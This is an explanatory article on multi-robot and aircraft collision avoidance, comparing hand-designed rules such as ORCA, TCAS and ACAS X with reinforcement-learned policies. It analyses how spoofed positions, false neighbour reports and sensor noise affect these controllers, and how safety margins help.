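# Learned and hand-designed multi-robot collision avoidance under spoofed inputs

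## How do robots avoid each other, and what is a spoofed input?

Multi-robot collision avoidance is the task of keeping vehicles such as warehouse robots, swarming drones and airliners apart while each travels to its own destination. In centralised systems, one server knows every vehicle's start and goal and plans all the paths together. In decentralised systems, each vehicle computes its own motion from what it senses and what its neighbours report. This removes the server as a single point of failure, but each vehicle then relies on information that may be wrong.

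An observation is the information a robot's controller receives about the robot and its surroundings, and it can differ from the true state. A spoofed input is an observation that someone has deliberately falsified, such as a wrong satellite position or a report of an aircraft that is not there. Engineers have long written collision-avoidance rules by hand, and researchers now also train neural networks to avoid collisions. Whether spoofing disrupts trained controllers more or less easily than hand-written ones depends on how each kind turns observations into motion and on which observation is false.

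### One control cycle

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) divides a drone swarm's control loop into four steps. Each drone first reads its position and velocity from its sensors, then exchanges these values with the other drones by radio. Its controller next computes the differences, such as the distance to each neighbour and their relative velocity. Finally, the controller uses these differences to compute a command, the drone moves, and the loop repeats. The command is a weighted compromise between moving towards the destination, away from anything too close, and towards swarm members that have drifted too far away. The designers set the weights.

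Aircraft systems add a more careful estimate of the state. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes ACAS X, the planned successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is mandatory on large passenger and cargo aircraft. Every second, the ACAS X software combines new measurements with models of aircraft motion and sensor error to produce a probability distribution over the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. It uses that distribution to select its advice to the pilot. This estimate smooths out ordinary noise, but it probably helps less against deception because the sensor model describes accidental errors.

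Each command also changes the geometry that the sensors measure in the next cycle. Engineers call the controller and the moving vehicle, considered together over time, the closed loop. A single bad decision may do no harm if the next cycle corrects it, but a false input that lasts for many cycles can move the vehicle a long way.

### Three kinds of controller

A hand-designed planner follows a rule that engineers wrote. TCAS is the longest-serving example. Its software extends both flight paths in straight lines and computes the time to closest approach and the miss distance. If both are small, it models a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot reacts after 5 seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest vertical rate that gives enough separation. This core is fairly simple, but a great many extra rules and settings have been added to compensate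 for sensor noise and variation between pilots.

Ground robots and drones more often use geometric rules. The best known is ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), which excludes velocities that would lead to a collision and has each of two robots make half of the correction. *Learning Interaction-Aware Trajectory Predictions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2021) lists ORCA with artificial potential fields and control barrier functions. In an artificial potential field, obstacles repel the robot and the goal attracts it. Control barrier functions restrict the robot's commands so that a measure of safety stays non-negative. Such rules need little computation, but robots using them typically plan only one time step ahead.

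A learned policy is a neural network that turns observations into motion commands. The network is a long formula arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Its output feeds the next layer. A training program sets the weights. In supervised learning, the program adjusts them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples. The network steers a robot, usually a simulated one, and a scoring rule adds points for good outcomes and subtracts them for bad ones. The program then adjusts the weights to make the commands that earned more points more likely.

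*Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Long, Fan and colleagues, 2017) describes a policy of this kind, trained for wheeled robots. Its inputs are the last three sweeps of a laser scanner (512 distances per sweep, over a half circle, out to 4 metres), the distance and direction to the goal, and the robot's current speed and turning rate. Its output is a new speed and turning rate. The reward is +15 for reaching the goal and −15 for a collision, with smaller terms that reward progress and penalize sharp turning. All the robots share one network and pool their experience. Training began with 20 robots in open space, moved on to 58 robots in more varied scenes, and took 12 hours on one computer. The avoidance behaviour is spread across the finished network's weights, and no safe distance is stated explicitly.

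Long and colleagues call their policy "sensor-level" because it works from raw distance readings. ORCA is "agent-level" because it needs each neighbour's position, velocity and shape, which a tracking system or a radio message must supply. Some learned policies are agent-level too. For spoofing, the type of input a controller uses may matter as much as whether it is learned or hand-designed, since a false radio report about a neighbour cannot affect a controller that reads only a laser scanner.

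ACAS X stores its rule in a table that a computer calculates by optimisation. Engineers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a penalty for each outcome. A near mid-air collision carries a large penalty, an advisory to the pilot carries a small one, and reversing an advisory adds a further penalty. The program then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For every state one step earlier, it averages the penalties of the states that could follow each action, weighted by their probabilities, and records the action with the lowest expected penalty. It repeats this for each earlier step. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

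The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, has larger tables. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that it describes an encounter by seven values: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, the distance between them, two angles, two speeds and the previous advisory. For horizontal conflicts, it chooses among five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict". It has one table for each of the five possible previous advisories, and each table covers nearly 90 million states.

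With an optimised table, engineers specify the model and the penalties, and the rule is computed from them. The rule therefore doesn't account for situations the model leaves out. For example, the model used to optimise ACAS X did not represent approaches to parallel runways. In simulations of those approaches, ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS, although it issued 40% fewer overall.

The labels "learned" and "hand-designed" are used loosely. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a Massachusetts computing centre, describes the family as using machine learning, although the tables come from the backward calculation above and involve no neural network. Real systems also mix the approaches, so any comparison of learned with hand-designed controllers has to specify which component was learned. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a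 network trained to approximate the ACAS Xu table, which was too large for existing avionics. Boniol and colleagues mention designs that keep pieces of the original table as a "safety net" for the regions where such a network is unreliable. Other designers feed a learned prediction of the neighbours' motion into a conventional planner. Long and colleagues concede that their learned policy cannot replace a global path planner in complex, crowded environments.

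### Four kinds of bad information

Random noise is present in every sensor. Its errors change from one reading to the next, and nobody has chosen them to do harm.

A robot can also be wrong about its own position. In satellite spoofing, someone sends a receiver counterfeit signals that make it compute the wrong location. The effect depends on how the robots locate one another. In a swarm that shares positions by radio, the affected drone transmits its wrong position in a genuine message, so its neighbours compute wrong distances as well. Encrypting the messages does not prevent this. Yao and colleagues found in simulation that one drone with a false position can lead other members of the swarm to collide or stop making progress. A false position would give a robot like the one Long and colleagues trained the wrong direction to its goal, but the laser distances to its neighbours would stay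 correct.

A false report about a neighbour doesn't alter the robot's data about itself. It can misplace a real neighbour, so that the robot steers into occupied space. It can also invent a neighbour, so that the robot swerves unnecessarily, or hide one, so that the robot takes no evasive action. Such reports matter more as aviation makes more use of broadcast positions. Since 2020 most aircraft in US airspace have had to broadcast their satellite-derived position. TCAS makes limited use of these broadcasts and switches to interrogating the other aircraft by radio well before it issues an advisory. Kochenderfer and colleagues designed the ACAS X logic to accept any source of positions that meets set performance criteria, and they expected small aircraft to avoid collisions using the broadcasts, without the more expensive interrogation equipment.

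Finally, a neighbour may misbehave even when the controller observes it correctly. Checking the inputs cannot help in this case because they are true. The 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, happened this way, although nobody acted maliciously. TCAS told one crew to climb, but the pilot descended on an air traffic controller's instructions while the other aircraft descended as its own TCAS advised. The software of the time did not reverse the other aircraft's advisory to descend.

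*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) studied deliberate misbehaviour by using a single number to set how a robot's neighbour behaves. At 0.5 the neighbour does its half of the avoiding, at 0 it heads straight for its goal, and at −1 it always aims at the robot's projected position. Collisions became more frequent as the neighbour became more hostile. The paper's defence against errors in the neighbour's observed position also reduced these collisions, apparently just because it made the robot keep a greater distance.

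### Measuring vulnerability

Vulnerability, in what follows, means the rise in failures for a given kind and size of input error. If *F*(0) is the failure rate with true inputs, and *F*(*k*, ε) is the rate when errors of kind *k* can reach size ε, then

vulnerability = *F*(*k*, ε) − *F*(0).

The size limit ε is called the perturbation bound. Subtracting the baseline separates robustness to spoofing from good performance on unspoofed inputs. When Long and colleagues sent 20 simulated robots across a circle, 96.5% of robots using the learned policy reached their goals in time without a collision, compared with 78% using a version of ORCA adapted to wheeled robots. The researchers gave the ORCA robots every robot's true position and velocity. This result compares only the baselines, so either controller could still degrade faster under false inputs.

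Failure has at least three forms, which a single score can fail to distinguish. The obvious one is collision, which aviation researchers measure with the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the avoidance system divided by the probability without it. In simulation, Kochenderfer and colleagues obtained risk ratios of 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS.

Deadlock occurs when robots block one another and none makes progress. In *A Multimodal Stochastic Planning Approach for Navigation and Multi-Robot Coordination*, Gonzales, Oh and Moore (2025) address deadlock explicitly in planning by having robots exchange several candidate plans. Long and colleagues use a success rate that counts stopping short and crashing as the same failure.

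The remaining form of failure is needless evasion. In some situations, more than 80% of TCAS alerts come during normal procedures with no risk of collision, and an attacker who only wanted to disrupt traffic might just add more of them. A defence can also replace one failure with another. When Everett and colleagues set theirs to allow for very large position errors, the robot fled from its neighbour and never reached its goal, though the run would count as a success if only collisions were measured.

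### Why tolerance of noise proves little

A controller that works well with noisy sensors may still fail under a much smaller error chosen to do the most harm. For example, a deliberately oversimplified controller might add up the 1,536 distances in three laser sweeps and turn the robot when the total crosses a threshold. If each distance is wrong by 1 centimetre in a random direction, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically off by about √1,536, or 39, centimetres, but an attacker who gives every error the same sign can shift the total by 1,536 centimetres.

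Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a general version for classifiers, which are functions that assign an input to one of several classes. Let *r* be the length of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and *d* the number of values in each input. Only about 1/√*d* of the length of a random change points across the boundary between two classes, so random noise must reach a length of roughly √*d* × *r* before the answer changes. The proof covers linear classifiers and others whose boundaries curve gently enough. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear example with 2,500 values per input, in which the classifier tolerates at least 15 times more random noise than worst-case noise.

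An attacker often needs to control only some of the inputs. If the attacker can search only *m* randomly chosen dimensions out of *d*, the required length is about √(*d*/*m*) × *r*. With 1% of the dimensions, that is 10*r*, which may still be small in absolute terms.

This argument depends on the number of inputs, not on learning, so it would apply equally to a hand-written rule that read 1,536 laser distances. It matters far less for a planner that reads two coordinates per neighbour, since √2 is only about 1.4.

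A network with few inputs can still be misled. Everett and colleagues also tested a small network with four inputs on cartpole, a standard exercise in which the controller balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a point for each time step, up to 200. The network scored 200 with perfect measurements. Random errors of up to 0.5 in each input reduced the average to 145. Errors chosen to mislead the network reduced the average to 105, even though they were limited to 0.075, less than a sixth of the limit on the random errors. Everett and colleagues approximated the most harmful error instead of computing it exactly, so the true worst-case score could be even lower.

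Four inputs would suggest a gap of about two, so there is probably another cause, most likely the way errors add up over time. Random errors partly cancel from one step to the next, while chosen errors can push the same way at every step. If so, this applies equally to a hand-designed planner that receives a steady false offset. The offset need not be large. Yao and colleagues note that most defences built for single drones ignore satellite position errors of up to about 10 metres because they cannot distinguish them from the receiver's ordinary error.

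## How does a false position defeat a hand-designed avoidance rule?

A false position can make a collision course look like a near miss, so a hand-designed planner does not turn to avoid the collision. Many such planners predict collisions by extending each robot's path in a straight line and calculating how close the robots will come. The position error needed to defeat this check can be calculated from the geometry of the velocity obstacle, which ORCA and several related rules use.

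### The velocity obstacle

A robot's velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision with a neighbour if the neighbour kept its present velocity. Suppose both robots are discs. Let *p* be the neighbour's position minus the robot's own, *w* the robot's velocity minus the neighbour's, and *R* the sum of the two radii. After *t* seconds the relative position is *p* − *tw*, and the discs touch or overlap when its length is at most *R*. The robots therefore collide if

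|*p* − *tw*| ≤ *R* for some *t* ≥ 0.

A controller doesn't have to test every value of *t*. Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*, rewrite the separation as

|*p* − *tw*|² = |*w*|²(*t* − *T*)² + *d*².

Here *T* = (*p* · *w*)/|*w*|² is the time of closest approach. The separation at that time is the miss distance *d* = |*p*| sin α, where α is the angle between *w* and the direction of the neighbour. Two robots that are not yet touching are on a collision course exactly when *T* is positive and *d* is at most *R*. If *T* is negative, they have already passed their closest point. TCAS uses the same two quantities.

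Since *d* depends on the angle α, the colliding values of *w* fill a wedge, called the collision cone, centred on the direction of the neighbour. Its half-angle is arcsin(*R*/|*p*|), which is 5.7 degrees for a combined radius of 1 metre and a distance of 10 metres. Adding the neighbour's velocity to every velocity in the cone gives the velocity obstacle. Planners often count only collisions due within the next τ seconds, which removes the slowest relative velocities from the cone so that the robot doesn't react to conflicts that are still far off.

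### How ORCA divides the correction

A robot among passive moving obstacles can pick a velocity outside every velocity obstacle. In *Independent Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots with Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles*, Snape, van den Berg and colleagues explain why this works badly when two robots both do it. Each robot swerves far enough to clear the other without help. Their original velocities are then safe again, so both turn back and the conflict returns. An earlier remedy had each robot make half of the swerve, but the robots could still dodge from side to side if they disagreed about which way to pass.

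Jur van den Berg and colleagues introduced ORCA in 2011. *Multi-robot collision avoidance with localization uncertainty* (Hennes, Claes and colleagues, 2012) describes the calculation. The controller finds *u*, the smallest change that takes the relative velocity out of the velocity obstacle. It then changes the robot's own velocity by half of *u* and relies on the neighbour to make an equal and opposite change, so that the relative velocity changes by the whole of *u*.

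Suppose two robots of radius 0.5 metres approach head-on from 10 metres apart, each at 1 metre per second. Their relative velocity is 2 metres per second, along the centre line of the cone. The nearest edge of the cone is 2 × (1/10) = 0.2 metres per second away, almost directly sideways, so each robot has to change its velocity by half that, 0.1 metres per second. Braking would take a much larger change.

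This half share becomes a limit on the robot's next velocity, *v*. If *v*₀ is its present velocity and *n* is a vector of length 1 in the direction of *u*, then the robot must satisfy

(*v* − *v*₀ − *u*/2) · *n* ≥ 0.

On a plot of all possible velocities, this condition permits only those on one side of a straight line perpendicular to *u*, a region called a half-plane. Each neighbour contributes one half-plane. From the region where they all overlap, the controller chooses the velocity closest to the one the robot would prefer, which is usually straight towards its goal. Linear programming, a standard method for problems with straight-line limits, finds this velocity quickly.

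The straight lines also exclude some safe velocities. Gopalakrishnan, Singh and colleagues (2016) point out in *Chance constraint based multi agent navigation under uncertainty* that ORCA leaves a much smaller set of velocities than the curved limits it approximates do. Any further restriction is therefore more likely to leave the robot with no permitted velocity.

### What the guarantee assumes

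ORCA guarantees that the robots will not collide for at least τ seconds, but only if several assumptions hold. Every controller must have the exact position, velocity and shape of each neighbour. The robots must be discs, or fit inside discs, and must be able to switch instantly to any velocity. All of them must follow the same rule, and the half-planes must have some region in common.

ORCA assumes that a robot can move at exactly the velocity chosen for it, but a robot with two driven wheels cannot move sideways, so it follows that velocity only approximately. Engineers can allow for the error by treating the robots as larger than they are. Hennes and colleagues describe one version of ORCA that doubles the robot's radius, which quadruples the area it is treated as occupying. They prefer another version that adds only the largest tracking error to the radius, because it enlarges the robot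 less.

The equal split fails when a neighbour holds its course, because the robot then has to make the whole of *u* itself. If it makes only its half, the relative velocity stays inside the cone. The controller recalculates every cycle and can make up much of the shortfall if there is time, but the guarantee no longer applies.

### A head-on approach with a false offset

In the earlier example of two robots 10 metres apart, the neighbour now holds its course while the other robot makes the whole correction. With true positions, the miss distance is zero and closest approach is 5 seconds away. Without a turn, the discs would touch after 4.5 seconds. The controller adds 0.2 metres per second of sideways motion, and the robots just clear each other.

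Now suppose that a false report places the neighbour 1.2 metres to the left of its true position in every cycle. Closest approach is still 5 seconds away, but the apparent miss distance is 1.2 metres. This exceeds the combined radius of 1.0 metre, so the calculation shows no conflict and the robot drives straight on. Because the offset is at right angles to the motion, the apparent miss distance stays at 1.2 metres however close the robots come. A controller running ten times a second would find no conflict in 45 checks before the collision.

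The rule uses only the difference between the robot's position and its neighbour's. It therefore makes no difference to the collision check whether the false position is the neighbour's or the robot's own, and equal errors in both would cancel. The same applies to other rules that use relative positions, including many flocking rules and control barrier functions.

The direction of the error matters as much as its size. If the report placed the neighbour 1.2 metres too far away along the line of travel, the controller would predict the closest approach 0.6 seconds too late, but it would still predict a miss distance of zero, so the robot would still turn.

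A false velocity has a different effect from a false position. Suppose the neighbour's reported position is correct, but its reported velocity includes a false sideways drift of 0.4 metres per second. When the robots are 10 metres apart, the apparent miss distance is almost 2 metres, so the check finds no conflict. As they approach, the drift has less time to separate them. The apparent miss distance falls below 1 metre when they are about 5 metres apart, which leaves roughly 2 seconds to turn.

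A position offset must exceed the combined radius to prevent ORCA from reacting at all, but a much smaller one can still cause a collision. ORCA makes the smallest correction that clears the reported position, leaving no margin. Suppose the combined radius is 1.0 metre and the reported position is 0.5 metres to the left of the real one. The robot turns right and passes the reported position at 1.0 metre, but it passes the real neighbour at only 0.5 metres, so the discs overlap.

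### Enlarging the combined radius

Designers usually protect against false positions by adding the perturbation bound, ε, to the combined radius, *R*. If each reported relative position is within ε of the true one, a robot that stays at least *R* + ε from the reported position also stays at least *R* from the true position.

In the example, a bound of 1.2 metres raises the combined radius to 2.2 metres. The apparent miss distance of 1.2 metres now counts as a conflict, so the controller turns the robot. The robot then passes 2.2 metres from the reported position and about 1.0 metre from the real neighbour, just enough to avoid a collision. The table shows the outcome for several offsets. The discs collide whenever the true miss distance is below 1.0 metre.

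| False sideways offset (m) | Combined radius used by the rule (m) | Does the robot turn? | True miss distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | No | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | Yes | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | Yes | 0.7 |
| 2.5 | 2.2 | No | 0 |

*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) applies the same idea to ships, where the bound widens the collision cone. In the head-on example, the half-angle at 10 metres grows from 5.7 to 12.7 degrees. Dietrich and colleagues give an exact construction for uncertainty regions of any convex shape and also allow for velocity errors.

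In one simulated crossing encounter, the true positions and velocities could lie anywhere within set limits. The velocity obstacle built from the central estimates contained none of the vehicle's possible velocities, so the ordinary check showed no danger. Yet 19.2% of 10,000 sampled combinations of position and velocity put the vehicle on a collision course. Ordinary measurement error can therefore hide a conflict in the same way as a deliberately false position.

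Hennes and colleagues measured the benefit of a margin in simulations where two to eight robots started on a circle of radius 1.8 metres and had to cross to the opposite side. Each robot estimated its own position from a laser scanner and its wheel movements, then broadcast it to the others. To make the estimate, it kept a set of candidate positions, each weighted by how well it matched the laser readings. The improved controller enlarged the disc representing the robot until it covered a chosen share of the total weight.

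With eight robots and poor initial estimates, ORCA without the margin produced 391 collisions, spread over 35 of 50 runs, while ORCA with the margin produced one. The average position error was about 12 centimetres for both, so the margin probably accounts for most of the difference. Even with exact initial estimates, which cut the average error to about 6 centimetres, ORCA without the margin produced 17 collisions.

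### The cost in crowded spaces

A margin takes up room around every neighbour, including those whose positions are correct. In the example, a robot without the margin can pass between two stationary neighbours whose centres are 2 metres apart. With the margin, the centres must be at least 4.4 metres apart. It would take 16 stationary neighbours, evenly spaced in a circle 5 metres from the robot, to block every direction of travel without the margin, but only 7 with it.

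Roboticists call the extreme outcome the freezing robot problem. Overly cautious predictions about many nearby people can together rule out every possible movement (*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, 2018). Performance can decline well before the robot stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not freeze until density reached 0.55.

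In *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells*, Zhu, Brito and Alonso-Mora (2022) measured the trade-off between safety and efficiency for a different position-based rule. It confines each robot to the area closer to itself than to any neighbour, minus a border for its own size. The robots had a radius of 20 centimetres, and the random position errors had standard deviations of 4 to 6 centimetres in each direction. When the researchers added a 10% margin to the radius, or 2 centimetres, an average of 28% of the robots collided in runs with 32 robots. A 100% margin prevented all collisions but made the robots less efficient. A method that calculated the margin from the estimated uncertainty also prevented all collisions, and it reduced the distance travelled by 10.1% and the completion time by 14.4% compared with the 100% margin.

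Part of the inefficiency comes from treating every error within the bound as equally likely. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues instead let a robot use any velocity that avoids a collision with at least a chosen probability. In a two-robot encounter, enlarging the radius to cover 68% of the position uncertainty limited one robot to 59% of its current speed, while the probabilistic rule allowed 67%. Raising the coverage to 80% lowered these limits to 40% and 50%. In this small test, the increase in coverage reduced the speed limit by 17 to 19 percentage points, compared with a difference of 8 to 10 points between the two methods.

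With more vehicles, a fixed margin can leave ORCA with no velocity that meets all its constraints. In *SwarmCCO*, Arul and Manocha (2020) simulated drones exchanging places across a circle with noisy positions and velocities. Under the heavier noise, a controller that ignored the uncertainty had collisions in 58 of 100 trials with ten drones, even though it treated each drone as having twice its real radius. A probabilistic version of ORCA, set to 90% confidence, reduced this to between 4 and 6 trials. Arul and Manocha also tried enlarging the drones' volumes to cover the uncertainty, but with eight and ten drones this method often found no velocity that met all the constraints.

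A margin also produces false alarms. Dietrich and colleagues compared the enlarged velocity obstacle with the exact collision test in five kinds of encounter, again sampling positions and velocities within set limits. In parallel encounters, 21.2% of the samples were on collision courses, but the enlarged obstacle flagged every sample. In collinear encounters, 1.9% were on collision courses and the enlarged obstacle flagged 99.9%. False alarms are expected from a worst-case method, because it reports a conflict if any error within the bound could cause one.

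### Errors beyond the bound and missing neighbours

The margin protects only against offsets up to the chosen bound. With a margin of 1.2 metres, an offset of 1.5 metres still triggers a turn, but the robot passes only 0.7 metres from its neighbour and they collide. An offset above 2.2 metres again prevents any turn. A designer could raise the bound, but satellite position errors can be large compared with small robots. To cover the 10-metre errors that Yao and colleagues describe, the designer would have to increase the combined radius in the example from 1 to 11 metres. The two robots start only 10 metres apart, so they would be in conflict before moving.

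Many practical margins do not use a strict bound. Snape and colleagues add one standard deviation of each robot's position error to its radius. If two robots have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, about 37% of their relative position errors will exceed the combined margin. The margin was adequate for their tests, where an overhead camera located four robots to within 10 millimetres.

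Calculating the margin from the controller's own estimate of uncertainty saves space, but deliberate falsification can undermine it. The method of Hennes and colleagues treats a robot as larger when its candidate positions are scattered. If a false signal led the program to a precise but wrong position, the candidates would probably cluster there and the margin would shrink. Hennes and colleagues mention a similar error that can occur without an attacker, in which a robot may locate itself in the wrong one of two corridors that look alike to its laser. They avoided this in their experiments by starting the program near the true position.

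The probabilistic methods have the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues assume that errors are normally distributed around the true position, and that a robot's estimate of its neighbour's position matches the neighbour's own estimate. Arul and Manocha tested errors that did not average to zero, but their controller could sample from the distribution of those errors. An attacker who chose a new offset would not supply such samples.

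No margin, however large, protects a robot from a neighbour that is missing from its input. ORCA calculates one half-plane for each reported neighbour, so an unreported one adds no constraint. A robot that relied on broadcast positions might have no other way to detect that neighbour. Hennes and colleagues chose broadcasts partly because their robots carried laser scanners on top and offered very little surface for one another's lasers to hit. Their controller extends a neighbour's last reported motion to allow for message delays, but it cannot do this for a neighbour that has never reported, and it predicts the wrong position if the neighbour turns.

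Designers can allow for a gap in sensor coverage if they know where it is. *Collision Avoidance with Limited Field of View Sensing* describes a velocity-obstacle method that guarantees collision-free manoeuvres for robots that can sense only part of their surroundings. But if someone suppresses a neighbour's broadcast, the remaining input can be identical to the input from empty space, so the controller has no known gap to allow for.

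## Do learned policies cope better with ordinary sensor noise?

A designer who adds a safety margin to ORCA first has to decide how large the position errors can be. Learned policies may not need this step, because training on noisy readings can teach a network to keep a suitable distance without anyone specifying it. Several learned policies work well with noisy sensors. It is less clear whether they cope better than a hand-designed planner with a margin, because the early comparisons mostly gave the planner exact positions and so did not test its response to noise.

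### Neighbour positions or range readings

Some learned policies take each neighbour's position and velocity as inputs, as ORCA does. *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Long and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example by Y. F. Chen and colleagues, who trained a network on encounters between two robots. The network needed exact values for both robots. A later version estimated these values with several sensors, but software had to pick out and track every nearby object, which took a lot of computing and could introduce new errors.

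Hart and Okhrin (2022), in *Enhanced method for reinforcement learning based dynamic obstacle avoidance*, trained a policy of this type for one vehicle among up to three moving obstacles. Two inputs describe the vehicle's own speed and turning rate. Six more describe each obstacle: its distance, its speed, two angles, and the predicted time and distance of closest approach. TCAS and velocity-obstacle planners also calculate the last two, so the network received part of the geometry already worked out. The reward was +1 for getting past the obstacles and −1 for a collision.

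Hart and Okhrin found that policies trained mostly on risky but solvable scenes did much better than a policy trained on scenes with randomly placed obstacles, which passed only 70 to 75% of the tests. By their measure, about 36% of the random scenes involved no risk of collision, and in another 24% a collision was unavoidable.

Sensor-level policies work from raw range readings, so they skip the tracking step, but the network has to extract the neighbours' positions and movements from hundreds of numbers.

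### Learning to imitate ORCA

In *Deep-Learned Collision Avoidance Policy for Distributed Multi-Agent Navigation*, Long, Liu and Pan (2016) trained a sensor-level policy to imitate ORCA. They placed a simulated robot among 3 to 10 others with random positions and velocities, then ran ORCA for one time step. ORCA calculated its answer from the neighbours' exact positions, velocities and sizes. The network had to reproduce that answer from a simulated laser scan of 360 distances, one per degree, out to 4 metres. A matching program compared successive scans to estimate how each point was moving, which brought the scanner inputs to 1,080. The network also received the robot's preferred velocity.

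The researchers produced about 310,000 examples this way. They added random errors to the scanner readings, with standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.05 (presumably metres), and discarded cases where ORCA's output led to a collision. They also varied ORCA's safety radius and time horizon, so the examples included both cautious and bold manoeuvres.

The finished network picks one of 61 groups of similar velocities. On examples held back from training, it picked the same group as ORCA only 33% of the time, compared with 64% on the training examples. Some of these mismatches were probably harmless, since adjacent groups contain similar velocities. A hand-written routine then tries several velocities from the chosen group and takes the one with the most clearance from obstacles. If even that velocity would cause a collision, the routine slows the robot. Some of the policy's success may therefore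 be due to this routine and not to the network.

Long, Liu and Pan compared the learned policy with two versions of ORCA, one with no margin and one with a 30-centimetre margin, in six simulated scenes. The robots had a radius of 20 centimetres. Without the margin, ORCA's smallest clearance in each scene ranged from 0.4 centimetres down to an overlap of 1.6 centimetres. With the margin, it ranged from 26 to 30 centimetres. The learned policy's smallest clearance ranged from 1 to 28 centimetres, and was less than that of ORCA with the margin in five of the six scenes. The learned policy was about as fast as ORCA with the margin, or faster, and it passed closer to obstacles in cluttered scenes than in open ones. Passing closer can save time, but a clearance of 1 centimetre leaves almost no room for an unexpected position error.

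In a harder scene with an L-shaped wall, ORCA failed in 15 of 100 random starts and the learned policy in 2. Failures included both severe collisions and robots that never reached their goals. The paper's illustration of an ORCA failure shows a robot stuck behind the wall, which can happen even with perfect sensors because ORCA looks only a short way ahead.

ORCA had some advantages in the tests, because it had exact information about its neighbours and the researchers adjusted its time horizon for each scene. However, the paper does not give the noise level used or show how the failure rate changed as noise increased. The result therefore shows better navigation around one kind of obstacle, but does not isolate the effect of noise.

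### Learning by trial and error

A year later, Long and colleagues replaced the teacher with reinforcement learning, using the laser inputs and reward described earlier. They trained the network in seven kinds of scene. In one, robots crossed a circle to the opposite side, and another had randomly placed robots, goals and obstacles. The other five had fixed walls and obstacles, with random starts and goals inside chosen areas. They left obstacles out of the first stage of training because a network that started on all seven scenes learned more slowly.

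The researchers compared this policy with NH-ORCA, the version of ORCA that adds a small tracking margin for robots with two driven wheels. They also trained a network of the same design by supervised learning on about 800,000 examples. Fan and colleagues repeated the tests in 2018 with a revised policy and a hybrid controller. The table shows the percentage of robots that crossed the circle in time without a collision, averaged over 50 runs.

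| Robots | Supervised network | NH-ORCA | Reinforcement learning, 2017 | Reinforcement learning, 2018 | Hybrid, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 61.3 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 63.3 | 90.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | – | 80.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | – | 78.0 | 96.5 | 98.3 | 100 |

The supervised network did worse than NH-ORCA in every test, so learning alone does not explain the advantage of the other policies. The supervised network probably did worse partly because it was trained on separate examples, whereas reinforcement learning exposed the robots to the later consequences of their own mistakes.

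Fan and colleagues' hybrid controller uses different rules at different distances from an obstacle. In open space, a conventional feedback controller drives the robot straight to its goal. At intermediate distances, the learned policy takes over. Very close to an obstacle, the controller limits the robot's speed and divides all the laser distances by 1.25 before passing them to the network, so an obstacle 1 metre away appears to be 0.8 metres away. This is a hand-designed safety margin for a learned policy, similar in purpose to enlarging the radius in ORCA.

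### What the comparisons held equal

Long et al. and Fan et al. both gave NH-ORCA exact positions and velocities, so sensor noise cannot have caused its failures. The failures probably came from congestion, the limits on how wheeled robots can move, or the choice of settings.

Neither paper gives the settings used for NH-ORCA or the noise level of the simulated laser, though Fan and colleagues mention that they added sensor noise during training. The NH-ORCA results are identical in the two papers, but the reinforcement learning results changed. The researchers apparently revised their own policy and reused the old NH-ORCA results.

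The learned policies' advantage also depends on the test scene. The circle resembles one of the seven training scenes, and it is unusually difficult because all the robots meet in the middle. When Fan and colleagues sent 15 robots between random points, about 96% of the NH-ORCA robots succeeded, compared with nearly 100% for the learned policies. This gap of about 4 percentage points compares with 19 for 15 robots on the circle.

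The 2018 paper's separate robustness tests vary the robots and the crowding, but not sensor accuracy. With the hybrid controller, about 3% of robots failed when their radius was twice that of the robots used in training. When robots could move at twice the training speed, the hybrid controller's collision rate stayed below 10%, while the failure rate of the learned policy alone rose quickly. Collisions increased sharply when the controller ran fewer than three times a second.

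Fan and colleagues tested their learned policy on real robots with ordinary sensor noise. The laser scanner was accurate to about 3 centimetres at distances up to 1 metre and to 3% of the distance beyond that, or 12 centimetres at 4 metres. A radio positioning system located each robot to within about 15 centimetres. Small groups of robots avoided one another, and a simulated warehouse operation ran for more than half an hour without a fault. The robots' paths became less smooth when their number rose from two to four, which Fan and colleagues attributed mainly to positioning errors and differences in hardware.

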